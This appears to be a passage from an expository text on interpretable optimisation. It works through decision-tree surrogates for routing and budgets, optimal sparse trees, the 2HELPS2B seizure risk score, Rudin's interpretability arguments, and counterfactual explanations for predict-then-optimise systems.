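| Comparison | Cost of interpretability in the five-project example |
|---|---|
| The best of the rule's own four pairs in each scenario | Nothing: the rule always selects the cheapest of the four |
| The possible saving over a fixed pair | A quarter of the saving |
| The lowest possible total | 19% more (63 instead of 53) |

To isolate the effect of the questions, Goerigk and Hartisch compared their greedy rules with a method that also picks a few routes but can assign each scenario to any of them without following a rule. They used larger artificial grids with 180 road segments. With four routes and enough scenarios to learn from, the rules performed about three percentage points worse on new scenarios. The gap was larger with few scenarios.

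There are two reasons to expect a bigger gap elsewhere. First, the unrestricted method had only as much computing time as the greedy method needed. With two routes, the rule beat it on the training scenarios, which would be impossible if the unrestricted method had finished its search. Second, the researchers generated the scenarios from a few types of traffic, which suits a rule with a few routes.

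Real traffic was much harder. The Chicago data contain 4,363 snapshots of traffic speeds, taken over 46 days on a network of 1,308 road segments. Goerigk and Hartisch built rules from half of the snapshots, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 random start-destination pairs.

| Questions allowed | Two routes | Four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time on any road segment, day of the week or time of day | 12.1% | 17.6% |
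| Day of the week or time of day only | 1.8% | 2.7% |

*The percentages are average performance on snapshots that the rules were not built from.*

A rule such as "Before 7 am, take this road" is easy to follow because a driver always knows the time, but the best rules of this kind captured less than a fifth of the possible improvement over a fixed route. When the method could choose any condition, 91 of the 100 two-route rules depended on the traffic on a particular road segment, often along the shore of Lake Michigan, and a driver would need live data to follow them.

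Goerigk and Hartisch conclude that using interpretable rules worsens results by only a few percentage points. This holds on the artificial grids when the rules are compared with choosing freely among the same small number of routes. They made no such comparison in Chicago, so that experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the simple questions and how much from having only four routes. A transport manager probably cares more about the total loss than its causes, and would also want it expressed in minutes. If the fixed route is already nearly as fast as the best one, a rule can miss most of the possible improvement and still lose each driver very little time.

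### Leaving the details to the user

A route through a city can have more than 50 segments, and a rule that prescribes all of them leaves a driver with no alternative if one is closed. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* therefore proposes rules that prescribe only some features of a plan. A rule might prescribe the sequence of districts for a route, or how much to spend on marketing, production and research for an investment plan. The driver or manager decides the rest.

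The researchers tested this on the Chicago network, divided into eleven districts, with artificial travel times that followed four traffic patterns depending on the day and time. As before, a score of 0 matches the best fixed route and 1 matches the best route each time. They built each rule from ten scenarios and tested it on 1,000 others. Rules that prescribed exact routes scored 0.90 on the ten scenarios but 0.40 on the others, while rules that prescribed districts scored 0.95 and 0.86. The researchers' own example tree scored 0.89 on the new scenarios, slightly better than the optimised one.

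All of these rules used only the day and time, yet did far better than the 2.7% in the earlier Chicago experiment. The artificial traffic depends on the day and time by design, while real traffic is much less regular.

The measured performance of district rules also depends on work left to the user. The researchers assume that a driver who knows the districts will find the fastest route through them, and in the tests a solver found that route instead of a driver. Results on a grid of 81 junctions show how much this assumption matters.

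| Number of districts on the grid | Score of a rule with four options on new scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.88 |
| 81 | 0.52 |

With 81 districts, each junction is its own district, so the rule prescribes the whole route. With one district, the rule prescribes nothing, and the score is perfect because the solver handles the entire problem. A courier who knows the city might come close to the 0.88, but a tourist would not. The researchers recommend matching the features to what the user knows, but leave open how well the rules work when users choose badly.

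### Budgets that change gradually

A small tree can produce only a few different answers, which is awkward if the right answer changes gradually. Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2026), in *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation*, give the example of a factory that splits its budget between maintenance and innovation. Suppose past data suggest that the best share for maintenance is

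$$b = 0.6f + 0.2,$$

where $f$ is the share of production that machine failures disrupt. A tree with one question, "Is $f$ above 0.5?", can give only two answers. If $f$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the tree uses the average of the best shares on each side, the two methods compare as follows:

| Share of production disrupted | Maintenance budget under the formula | Maintenance budget under the tree |
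|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 51% | 51% | 65% |
| 90% | 74% | 65% |

The tree moves 30% of the budget from innovation to maintenance when disruption rises from 50% to 51%. The head of innovation could understand this rule and still find it absurd.

With several spending categories and many features, the formula becomes a table of weights, which people can read only if most of the weights are zero. Goerigk and colleagues try three ways to limit the number of nonzero weights: a maximum for each category, a maximum for the whole table, or a maximum number of features that all the categories share. As in the district rules, the formula sets only the budgets, and a manager then picks the projects.

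They compared the formulas with trees of up to two levels on artificial problems with 16 projects in four categories. Their exact method usually hit its one-hour time limit. With ten past scenarios and 24 non-zero weights, its budgets were almost optimal on those ten scenarios, but it showed clear signs of overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the past data that don't recur. Making the categories share the same few features reduced the overfitting. A faster method finds the best budgets for each scenario first and then fits a formula to them. It took a fraction of a second and overfitted less, though its results were usually somewhat worse. Some of the formulas beat the trees, but the researchers didn't test them on real data or ask anyone whether the formulas or the trees were easier to use.

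A formula can also give impossible answers for new cases, such as a negative budget or shares that add up to more than 100%. The researchers set negative shares to zero and rescale the rest. A manager who calculates budgets from the printed weights must make the same correction, so the full rule is slightly more complex than the formula alone.

### Staying close to past decisions

People often justify a decision by pointing out that they did the same thing last time. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues, in *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, build this into the objective. In a simplified form, their model is

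$$\min_{x \in X}\; \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{i \in S} \frac{d(x, x^i)}{1 + \delta_i}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the cost of plan $x$ today, $S$ contains the most similar past cases, and $x^i$ is the plan used in case $i$. The distance $d$ measures how much two plans differ, and $\delta_i$ measures how much case $i$ differs from today, so the most similar cases get the most weight. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the solver mainly minimises cost, and with $\alpha$ close to 0, it mainly keeps the plan close to those used in similar past cases.

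A dispatcher could then tell a driver, "You're taking the shore road because we took it on the five days most like today." In Goerigk and Hartisch's terms, the plan is explainable but not interpretable, because the driver gets a reason for today's route but no short rule for predicting tomorrow's.

Aigner and colleagues tested the model on the Chicago snapshots. Matching the plans from the five most similar cases as closely as possible made the route less than 3% worse than the best one. On an artificial network of two city grids joined by three bridges, even a fairly close match made the route about 20% worse.

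The 3% and the earlier 17.6% come from the same city but measure different things. The 3% is the extra travel cost compared with the best route, while the 17.6% is a share of the possible improvement over a fixed route. If a fixed route's travel cost were 3.6% above the best route's, a rule that captured 17.6% of the possible improvement would still be about 3% above it. The two experiments also used different journeys, so they can't show which method is better.

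The past plans in these tests were the shortest routes a solver found for the past traffic, not routes that drivers had chosen, so it is less surprising that staying close to them made the new routes only slightly worse. Real records would include habits and mistakes. The full model lets an analyst mark a past plan as one to avoid, but someone has to know that it was bad. Aigner and colleagues also warn that following precedent can be unfair, for example if the same people always get the unpopular shifts.

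Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Selection for Data-Driven Explainable Optimization*, look for a small set of traffic features such that days with similar traffic also have similar best routes. A feature can be the travel time on one road or the total for all roads in an area. The quality of the explanation depends on how "similar" is defined. They point out that a solution feature such as "the route leaves the starting point" would make any route match every past one, and so explain nothing.

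If a feature has the same value every day, all past days are equally similar, and the software can pick whichever ones have convenient routes. One version of the method prevents this by assuming that ties go to the least convenient days. Finding the best set of features is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The researchers instead start with a random set and keep swapping features while the results improve.

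In the city centre, using a few selected features often led to shorter routes than comparing every road, but on the full network it did slightly worse. It did better again for a journey within the southern part of the city, because traffic in the north has little effect on which southern route is fastest. Aigner and colleagues also give a small example with two parallel roads, in which the difference between the roads' travel times identifies the days with the same best route, but neither time alone nor their total does. A tree that tests only one road's travel time at each split would also have difficulty identifying those days.

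### When the rule selects a poor plan

A tree shows when to use a plan, but not why the plan is good. In scenario 4 of the project example, the rule selects projects 2 and 5 because project 2 costs 1 and project 3 costs 7. A manager who asks why it doesn't select projects 2 and 4 can't find the answer in the rule. That pair would in fact be better, since it costs 4 instead of 8. To find this out, someone has to compare the two costs or, in a larger problem, solve the original model again.

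The rule makes counterfactuals easy to find, because the user only has to see which answer would change. In scenario 1, projects 2 and 3 are both expensive, so the rule selects projects 1 and 5. If project 2 had cost 5 instead of 7, the rule would have selected projects 2 and 5. This counterfactual is accurate for the rule, but the switch would have been a bad one, because projects 2 and 5 would have cost 9 while projects 1 and 5 would still have cost 8. A counterfactual for the original model is much harder to compute, but it would not show this switch as an improvement.

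The rule can perform worse in a new scenario than in any scenario in the data. Suppose the five projects cost 2, 4, 7, 3 and 10. Each cost is within the range the company has seen before. The rule again selects projects 2 and 5, which cost 14 in total, while projects 1 and 4 would cost only 5. The questions don't cover projects 1, 4 and 5, so users get no warning.

A user can also misread a cost. Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2024), in *Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization*, give an example with two paths and five past scenarios, in which a one-question decision tree always selects the cheapest path, for a total cost of 36. In one scenario, a road segment costs 10 and the tree's threshold is 5. If the user reads the 10 as a 5, the tree selects a path that costs 18 instead of 4, and the total rises to 50. A different tree also has a total of 36 without errors, but an error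 of the same size raises it to at most 43 (based on the costs in their table; their text gives 41). They propose building such trees by minimising the total cost under the worst misreading of a given size. In their experiments, this made the rules slightly worse on correct data and considerably better on disturbed data.

The limits may change as well as the costs. Goerigk and Hartisch extend their model so that each plan must respect the limits in every past scenario that leads to it. But the plan may still be impossible tomorrow if a road is closed or a supplier has run out of stock. A planner could run the original model in the background and depart from the rule whenever it costs too much or its plan is impossible. This would avoid the worst losses, but on those days the shift worker could no longer predict the plan.

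## Trees and scoring systems fitted by optimisation

Goerigk and Hartisch use trees to choose plans, but trees can also predict outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. A bank that wants a readable predictor can search all small trees for the one that best fits its records. Because the bank can read the tree itself, it doesn't need the separate explanation that an opaque model would require.

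### The best small tree for 100 borrowers

Suppose the bank knows two things about each of 100 past borrowers:

| Missed payments | Income (thousands) | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one | 30 or more | 60 | 0 |
| At most one | Under 30 | 10 | 5 |
| More than one | 30 or more | 10 | 5 |
| More than one | Under 30 | 20 | 20 |

A tree sorts the borrowers into leaves, the ends of its branches, and makes the same prediction for everyone in a leaf. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present a program called GOSDT that looks for the tree $d$ with the lowest value of an error measure plus a penalty for size. If the measure is the share of wrong predictions, the objective is

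$$R(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) \neq y_i\big] + \lambda H_d.$$

The sum is the number of borrowers the tree misclassifies, $N$ is the total number of borrowers, and $H_d$ is the number of leaves. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point.

A tree that splits only on missed payments has two leaves. It misclassifies the five borrowers who missed more than one payment but repaid and the five who missed at most one but defaulted. Its objective value is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12.

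No tree can do better. Borrowers in the same row of the table answer every question the same way, so they always reach the same leaf. Any tree therefore misclassifies at least five borrowers in each of the two middle rows, for an error rate of at least 0.10. With three or more leaves, the total is at least 0.13. A single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone misclassifies 30 borrowers, for a total of 0.31.

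GOSDT uses bounds like this one to rule out large groups of trees without building them, much as branch and bound rules out groups of plans. Its best tree is proven optimal once the bounds show that no remaining tree could be better.

### What the proof adds

Since the 1980s, most programs have grown trees greedily, one question at a time, then pruned branches that don't help much. Lin and colleagues object that this tends to produce worse trees than necessary, and that the user can't tell how much worse.

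For example, suppose a pump fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and all four combinations of valve positions are equally common. Knowing the position of only one valve doesn't help predict failure. If a warning light matches the pump's condition 60% of the time, a greedy program will test the light first. It may then stop, with a tree that is right 60% of the time, or go on to test both valves in each branch, which takes eight leaves. A search of all trees finds one that is always right with only four leaves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar difference on a classic test dataset, where the standard greedy program CART produces a 16-leaf tree and GOSDT produces one with nine leaves.

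The proof of optimality also helps when the results are bad. If a greedy five-leaf tree predicts poorly, the bank doesn't know whether the problem is the search or the limit of five leaves. If the tree is provably the best with five leaves, a better search can't help, so the bank needs more leaves, better features or a different kind of model. A user who stops GOSDT early gets an upper bound on how far its best tree could be from the optimum.

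But the proof of optimality covers only the records and questions that the program received. To save time, some programs first discard questions about certain thresholds, such as particular income levels. Lin and colleagues built a dataset where this lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Three programs produced the same two figures, so each is the best possible for its own list of questions.

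The proof also doesn't show how well the tree will do on new borrowers. *Optimal Classification Trees* (Bertsimas and Dunn, 2017) compared optimised trees with CART on 53 datasets and found an average accuracy gain of one to two percentage points on new data. Trees that could combine several features in one question gained three to five points, though such questions are harder to read. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) found that, on COMPAS and credit data, a commercial program's larger optimised trees were more accurate on the training data but not on new cases, which suggests overfitting.

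Slow training limits what these methods can do. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the best programs in 2021 could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes if the tree was small enough. In *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*, Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos (2025) report 29% faster training than leading earlier methods based on integer optimisation, and up to 8% better accuracy on new data.

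### Points that a doctor can add up

A risk score is a short list of findings, each worth a few points, with a table that converts the total into a probability. Doctors have used such scores for decades. A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS2, a stroke score, while other teams round the weights of an ordinary regression. Ustun and Rudin (2016) warn in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that rounding can damage a score's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match what happens to patients.

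The RiskSLIM program searches directly over whole-number scores. It minimises a measure of error that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, plus a penalty for each finding that gets any points. A hospital can add its own requirements, such as a maximum number of findings, and compare the best scoring system with and without each requirement to see how much it reduces accuracy.

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a seizure risk score limited to six findings. Their data came from 5,427 recordings of electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalograms, or EEGs) at three hospitals.

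Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and her EEG shows lateralised periodic discharges, which are sharp waves that recur at regular intervals, mainly on one side of the brain. Hers recur once a second, and her EEG shows nothing else on the list.

| Finding | Points if present | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| Lateralised periodic discharges or either of two related patterns | 1 | 1 |
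| Earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 | 0 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than two per second | 1 | 0 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

Two points mean a predicted seizure risk of 27%.

The doctor can now answer most of the questions people ask about a forecast. The risk is 27% because the earlier seizure and the periodic discharges each add one point. A patient with the same EEG and no earlier seizure would have one point and a risk of 12%. If brief rhythmic discharges appeared in this patient's EEG, she would have four points and a risk of 73%. The doctor can work out the next patient's risk without a computer.

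Getting these answers from an opaque model would take an attribution, a counterfactual search and further runs, and the attribution might not predict the effect of any change. The doctor can also see what the score leaves out. Rudin gives a contrasting example from the courts, where many judges may not know that COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account.

### Whether the percentages are right

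Checking whether 27% is correct requires patient data, not just the score. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres.

| Score | Predicted risk | Had a seizure, original data | Had a seizure, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
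| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |

The predictions held up well, but 27% is too low for our patient. In both groups, 34% of patients with two points had a seizure. The whole-number points help to explain the error. The published risks follow the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3 - s}},$$

where $s$ is the score. As long as the exponent is a whole number, the risk can be 12%, 27% or 50% but nothing in between, so no choice of points could have produced 34%. A hospital could fix this by printing the observed rates in the table instead.

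The validation study also recommends how long to record to bring the risk of a later seizure below 5%: about one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for a score of 2 or more. The score cannot determine what risk is acceptable. The researchers chose 5%, but a hospital that is short of equipment might accept a higher risk.

The original study also measured how much predictive performance was lost by making the model interpretable. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, without rounding its weights or limiting the number of variables. They compared it with the interpretable model by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has a seizure gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't, with ties counting as half.

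| Model | AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 2HELPS2B, six findings | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| Ordinary method under the same limits | 0.821 | 8.9% |
| Unrestricted regression, 21 variables | 0.837 | 2.0% |

Limiting the model to six findings and whole-number points therefore reduced accuracy slightly. Under the same limits, RiskSLIM ranked patients no better than the ordinary method but gave much more accurate percentages. The study didn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the hospital gives up by not using one.

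### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that complex models often perform no better than simple ones on such data once an analyst has prepared the features well.

One of Rudin's examples is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and a team that included her won a prize with one. The three-rule CORELS model, which matches COMPAS in accuracy, is weaker evidence against neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

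Small models also leave less room for clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With six inputs, the figure would be about 6%. A test on clean data would not show this advantage.

Rudin also argues that people who understand a model can improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting them improved the predictions considerably. However, an analyst can also train an opaque model on the corrected data. The example is a good reason to build a readable model during a project, but it doesn't prove that the final model should be readable.

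Most of this evidence comes from problems that Rudin worked on, and results on other datasets differ. In tests by Spieker and colleagues, the 16 most accurate house-price models all used boosting, which adds up many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The best models on the wine data also all combined many trees. None of the linear models came within 15% of the lowest error on either task. But the researchers didn't try small optimised trees or point scores, so one of these might have come that close.

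These comparisons also leave out tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one. A small tree that is as accurate as boosting might still be less accurate than one of these networks, so a bank would have to test both on its own data.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data, to explain why accurate simple models might be common. A limited amount of data is rarely enough to identify a single best model. If many different models are nearly as good as the best, she argues, at least one of them is probably simple.

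In the example of the 100 borrowers, a four-leaf tree that uses both features has an error rate of 10%, and so does a two-leaf tree that uses only missed payments. The extra detail doesn't help, because half the borrowers in each middle row defaulted for reasons that aren't in the table. A complex model can gain little accuracy over a simple one when the outcome depends heavily on things nobody recorded.

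Rudin presents this as a theory, not a proof. A Rashomon set can be large and still contain no model a person can read, especially if the outcome depends on many features in combination. Even if a simple model exists, finding it may take a long search. A bank can't assume that a simple model will fit its data well just because one did for other banks.

She proposes two policies that would move the dispute from theory to testing. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A company that sells opaque models has little reason to look hard for a good tree, so a report based on a careless greedy search could understate how accurate trees can be. A proof of optimality would help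 by showing that no better tree of that size exists for the training data.

### Images and language

Small trees and scoring systems need features that mean something to people. A tree that splits on single pixels, which have no such meaning, would be inaccurate and hard to follow. The 2HELPS2B score can be simple partly because a trained specialist first reads the EEG and reduces hours of recording to a few yes-or-no answers.

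Rudin describes image-recognition networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, such a network might match the bird's head to that of a known clay-coloured sparrow, and its throat and feathers to those of other sparrows of the same species. The network bases its answer on a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

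The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, so they aren't a post-hoc explanation. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, and a person can't easily check why it rates two heads as similar. A person can read the last step like a score, but the steps before it remain opaque.

Language models are harder still. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that these models have no known interpretable form. This doesn't contradict Rudin's earlier position on tables of criminal records or loans, but it limits how far that position extends.

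Post-hoc explanations can also be useful where no readable model is available. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's illness. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

### Trees that nobody can read

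A tree is readable only if it is small. With ten yes-or-no questions on each path, a tree can have 1,024 leaves, and few people could describe what it does overall. Calling such a tree interpretable because it is a tree is the same mistake as calling a million-variable optimisation model transparent because someone wrote it down.

Rudin agrees that size matters, which is why the objective penalises it. She also notes that a large logical model can still give a short explanation of each case. In the 1,024-leaf tree, a refused applicant needs to read only her own ten answers, which determine the result exactly. But a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats people on low incomes would have to examine hundreds of paths.

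### Equally good trees with different reasons

The bank's two-leaf tree was one of at least two optimal trees. A tree that splits only on whether income is under 30 also misclassifies ten borrowers and has the same objective value, 0.12.

| Applicant | Tree using missed payments | Tree using income |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments, income of 25 | Refuse, because of missed payments | Refuse, because of low income |
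| Two missed payments, income of 50 | Refuse, because of missed payments | Approve |
| No missed payments, income of 25 | Approve | Refuse, because of low income |

The choice of tree changes the reason given to the applicant in the top row and the decisions for the other two. The bank can't use the proof of optimality to choose between the trees, since it applies equally to both. An applicant could fairly complain that her refusal depended on how the software broke a tie.

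Rudin replies that a choice of good models isn't necessarily bad, because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them. The bank might prefer the tree based on missed payments if it considers past conduct a fairer ground for refusal than income. Opaque models have the same problem, since two equally accurate networks can disagree about an applicant, and it is harder to see why. Whichever tree the bank uses, its stated reason is faithful because it determined the decision, but it isn't necessarily the only defensible reason.

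### Association and cause

A readable predictor still shows only correlations, so the problem with insulin levels and diabetes risk arises here too. A drug that removed the periodic discharges from our patient's EEG would lower her predicted risk from 27% to 12%, but it might not change her real risk. The points are so easy to read that a doctor could mistake them for a list of things to treat.

An opaque model trained on the same records would have the same limitation, but with the score, a neurologist can judge which of its six findings are likely to be causes and which are only signs. That judgement has to come from medical knowledge or an experiment, because a finding gets the same points whether it is a cause or a sign.

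People can also object to a factor once they see it, even if it predicts well. The version of the CORELS model that Rudin prints predicts arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, so a defendant's lawyer can see at once that it treats men and women differently. A 1928 parole score, which she describes as one of the earliest, added points for being a "recent immigrant".

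## Learned forecasts inside optimisation models

The workshop's owner can't know in advance what a chair will earn, so the 30 in the optimisation model may be a neural network's forecast based on past sales. In many planning systems, a learned model forecasts demand, prices or travel times, and a solver finds the best plan for those forecasts. Researchers call this predict-then-optimise.

Suppose the network's forecast of what a chair earns rises from 30 to 65 overnight, while a table still earns 40. The best plan changes from 10 chairs and 15 tables to 20 chairs and no tables. The owner can explain this change from the optimisation model alone, because the old plan is best only while a chair earns between 20 and 60. At 65, the old plan would earn 1,250 and the new plan earns 1,300. But the optimisation model contains no information about why the forecast is 65, so the owner has to examine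 the network to explain that.

### Networks that replace the solver

A developer can also train a network to output the plan itself. *Review of Learning-Assisted Power System Optimization* (Ruan, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a separate category from learned models that supply numbers to an optimisation model.

Suppose such a network recommends 9 chairs and 15 tables. The owner can easily check that this plan needs 39 hours and 57 planks, which is within the limits. But the network doesn't prove that the plan is the best one, and the plan earns 870 when 900 is possible. The owner needs a solver to find out how close the plan is to the best one.

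A network's plan may also break the limits. Ruan and colleagues warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, have difficulty taking physical constraints into account and may make large errors in unexpected situations. Penalising violations during training discourages them but doesn't rule them out.

A compromise is to use the network to speed up the solver. Ruan and colleagues describe a study of unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power stations to run. The researchers trained models on problems they had already solved to predict, for example, which constraints would not matter. This made solving 4.3 times faster on average with optimality still guaranteed, and 10.2 times faster without the guarantee. In those tests, the plans produced without the guarantee were not noticeably different.

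### Large attributions and unchanged plans

If the owner keeps the solver, they can use feature attribution to explain the forecast. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) describes a method for forecasting models already in use. The method replaces one part of the input, such as a current promotion, with a neutral baseline and measures how much the forecast changes.

Suppose the usual forecast for a chair is 30, a promotion adds 28 and warm weather adds 7. The promotion accounts for four fifths of the increase, but it would raise the forecast only to 58 on its own, so neither the promotion nor the weather alone would change the plan. The workshop switches to chairs because the two together push the forecast past 60.

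Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, proposes using Shapley's method to divide up the value of the decision instead of the forecast. For the workshop, the calculation could look like this:

| Information used | Forecast per chair | Best plan | Earnings if a chair earns 65 | Earnings if a chair earns 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 10 chairs, 15 tables | 1,250 | 1,100 |
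| Weather only | 37 | 10 chairs, 15 tables | 1,250 | 1,100 |
| Promotion only | 58 | 10 chairs, 15 tables | 1,250 | 1,100 |
| Both | 65 | 20 chairs | 1,300 | 1,000 |

If the forecast of 65 is right, using both pieces of information adds 50 to earnings. Neither adds anything alone, so Shapley's method assigns 25 to each, although the promotion moved the forecast four times as much as the weather did. If a chair turns out to earn only 50, using the same information lowers earnings by 100, and each piece is assigned −50. Smith distinguishes the first calculation, which uses the model's own prediction, from the second, which uses the actual outcome. A large gap between them is a sign that the forecasts are leading to bad plans. Smith's method can also attribute value to operational settings, which in the workshop might include the number of hours available.

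### The nearest situation in which another plan wins

With only one forecast, the owner can use the range of 20 to 60 to replace a question about the plan with one about the forecast, namely what would have kept it at or below 60. But a route planner may depend on forecasts for dozens of roads, and no single threshold determines the route. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore search through the forecast and the optimisation together for the smallest change in the context that would make a different plan better. The context is the set of features known when the decision is made, such as the time and the weather.

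In the systems they study, the learned model doesn't forecast a single number for each road. It gives each past observation a weight based on its similarity to the current context, and the solver finds the plan with the lowest weighted cost:

$$z^* \in \arg\min_{z \in Z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, c(z, y^i).$$

Here $x$ is the current context, $y^i$ is the outcome in past case $i$, such as that day's travel times, and $c(z, y^i)$ is what plan $z$ would have cost in that case. A nearest-neighbour model gives equal weight to the $k$ most similar cases and none to the rest. A decision tree gives equal weight to all past cases in the same leaf as $x$, and a random forest averages the weights from many trees.

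Suppose a single tree groups past days by departure time, with these average travel times in minutes:

| Departure | North route | South route | Coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 am | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| 7 to 10 am | 35 | 32 | 28 |
| After 10 am | 25 | 31 | 30 |

A courier who leaves at noon is told to go north and asks why she shouldn't take her usual south route. A relative explanation is a context in which her route is at least as good as the recommended one. The nearest is a departure just before 10, when south takes 32 minutes and north takes 35. An absolute explanation is a context in which her route is the best of all, so she would have to leave before 7. (Kurtz and colleagues use "relative" differently, for a plan that meets a cost target.)

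For a random forest, the search works as follows:

1. For each past case, calculate how much more the alternative plan would have cost than the recommended one.
2. Write an integer optimisation model in which the context can vary and yes-or-no variables record which leaf of each tree it falls into. This builds on Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, who explain ordinary predictions from groups of trees.
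3. Calculate the weights from the leaves, and require the weighted cost difference to be zero or less.
4. Minimise the distance from the actual context. The result is the nearest relative explanation.
5. For an absolute explanation, find the best plan in the new context. If it beats the alternative, exclude that combination of leaves, require the alternative to be at least as good as this plan too, and search again.

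In the courier's case, the search first finds the 7 to 10 period, but the coast road is faster, so it moves on to departures before 7. For nearest neighbours, the yes-or-no variables instead record which past cases are among the $k$ nearest. If the planning problem is a linear programme, the search can avoid the repeated steps by including dual values that prove the alternative is optimal.

When the solver finishes, it has proved that no closer context would favour the courier's route. But there may be no explanation to find. If the south route was slower on every past day, no choice of weights can make it faster on average, and the courier would learn that no context on record favours her route.

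Forel and colleagues measured how long the search takes with 200 past cases, using forests of 100 trees and models with ten nearest neighbours.

| Planning problem | Forest, relative | Forest, absolute | Neighbours, relative | Neighbours, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering 20 products | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 24 |
| Production and shipping | 0.5 | 14 | 4.1 | 53 |
| Shortest path | 1.4 | 5.5 | 24 | 142 |
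| Shortest path, judged by its worst outcomes | 45 | 49 | 38 | 204 |

*Average times in seconds.*

The forests were shallow, with at most four questions on each path. Allowing six questions raised the time for a relative explanation in the last problem to about four minutes. The averages also leave out cases where the two plans are equally good, which made up 42% of cases for the ordinary shortest-path problem with forests. In those cases, the courier would be told that her route is just as good.

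### A route through Los Angeles

Forel and colleagues also tried the method on Uber travel data for downtown Los Angeles, with 93 road segments and 1,000 past observations. At midday, the system recommended a northern route, which had the lowest average time over the worst 30% of outcomes. They asked when a southern route would be preferable. The search took 43 seconds for the relative explanation and 63 for the absolute one. In both explanations, the southern route would be best if "midday" became "AM" and the weather, day and month stayed the same.

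A dispatcher can understand that answer immediately, but it shows only that the order of the two routes reverses, not why. Forel and colleagues suggest that the reason is heavier traffic on the southern route at midday than in the early morning. It could equally be that the northern route gets worse in the morning while the southern one stays the same. To find out, an analyst would have to compare each route's travel times in both periods.

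### Neural forecasts

This search doesn't work for a neural network, which has no leaves or neighbours to track. *CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the context in small steps, using gradients to find which changes favour the alternative plan. The method works with any forecaster that has gradients, as long as the optimisation model's objective is a weighted sum.

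Their main test uses maps from the computer game Warcraft. A network estimates from a picture of the terrain how hard each area is to cross, and a solver finds the easiest path. Searching directly for the nearest picture with a different best path produced changes too subtle to mean anything to a person, as also happens with counterfactuals for image classifiers. The researchers therefore trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each map into 64 numbers and rebuild it. They searched over those numbers, penalising values unlike those of real maps, so that the changes looked more like changes in terrain.

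Unlike Forel and colleagues' method, this one isn't guaranteed to find the closest explanation. It also requires features that vary continuously, so it couldn't change "midday" to "AM".

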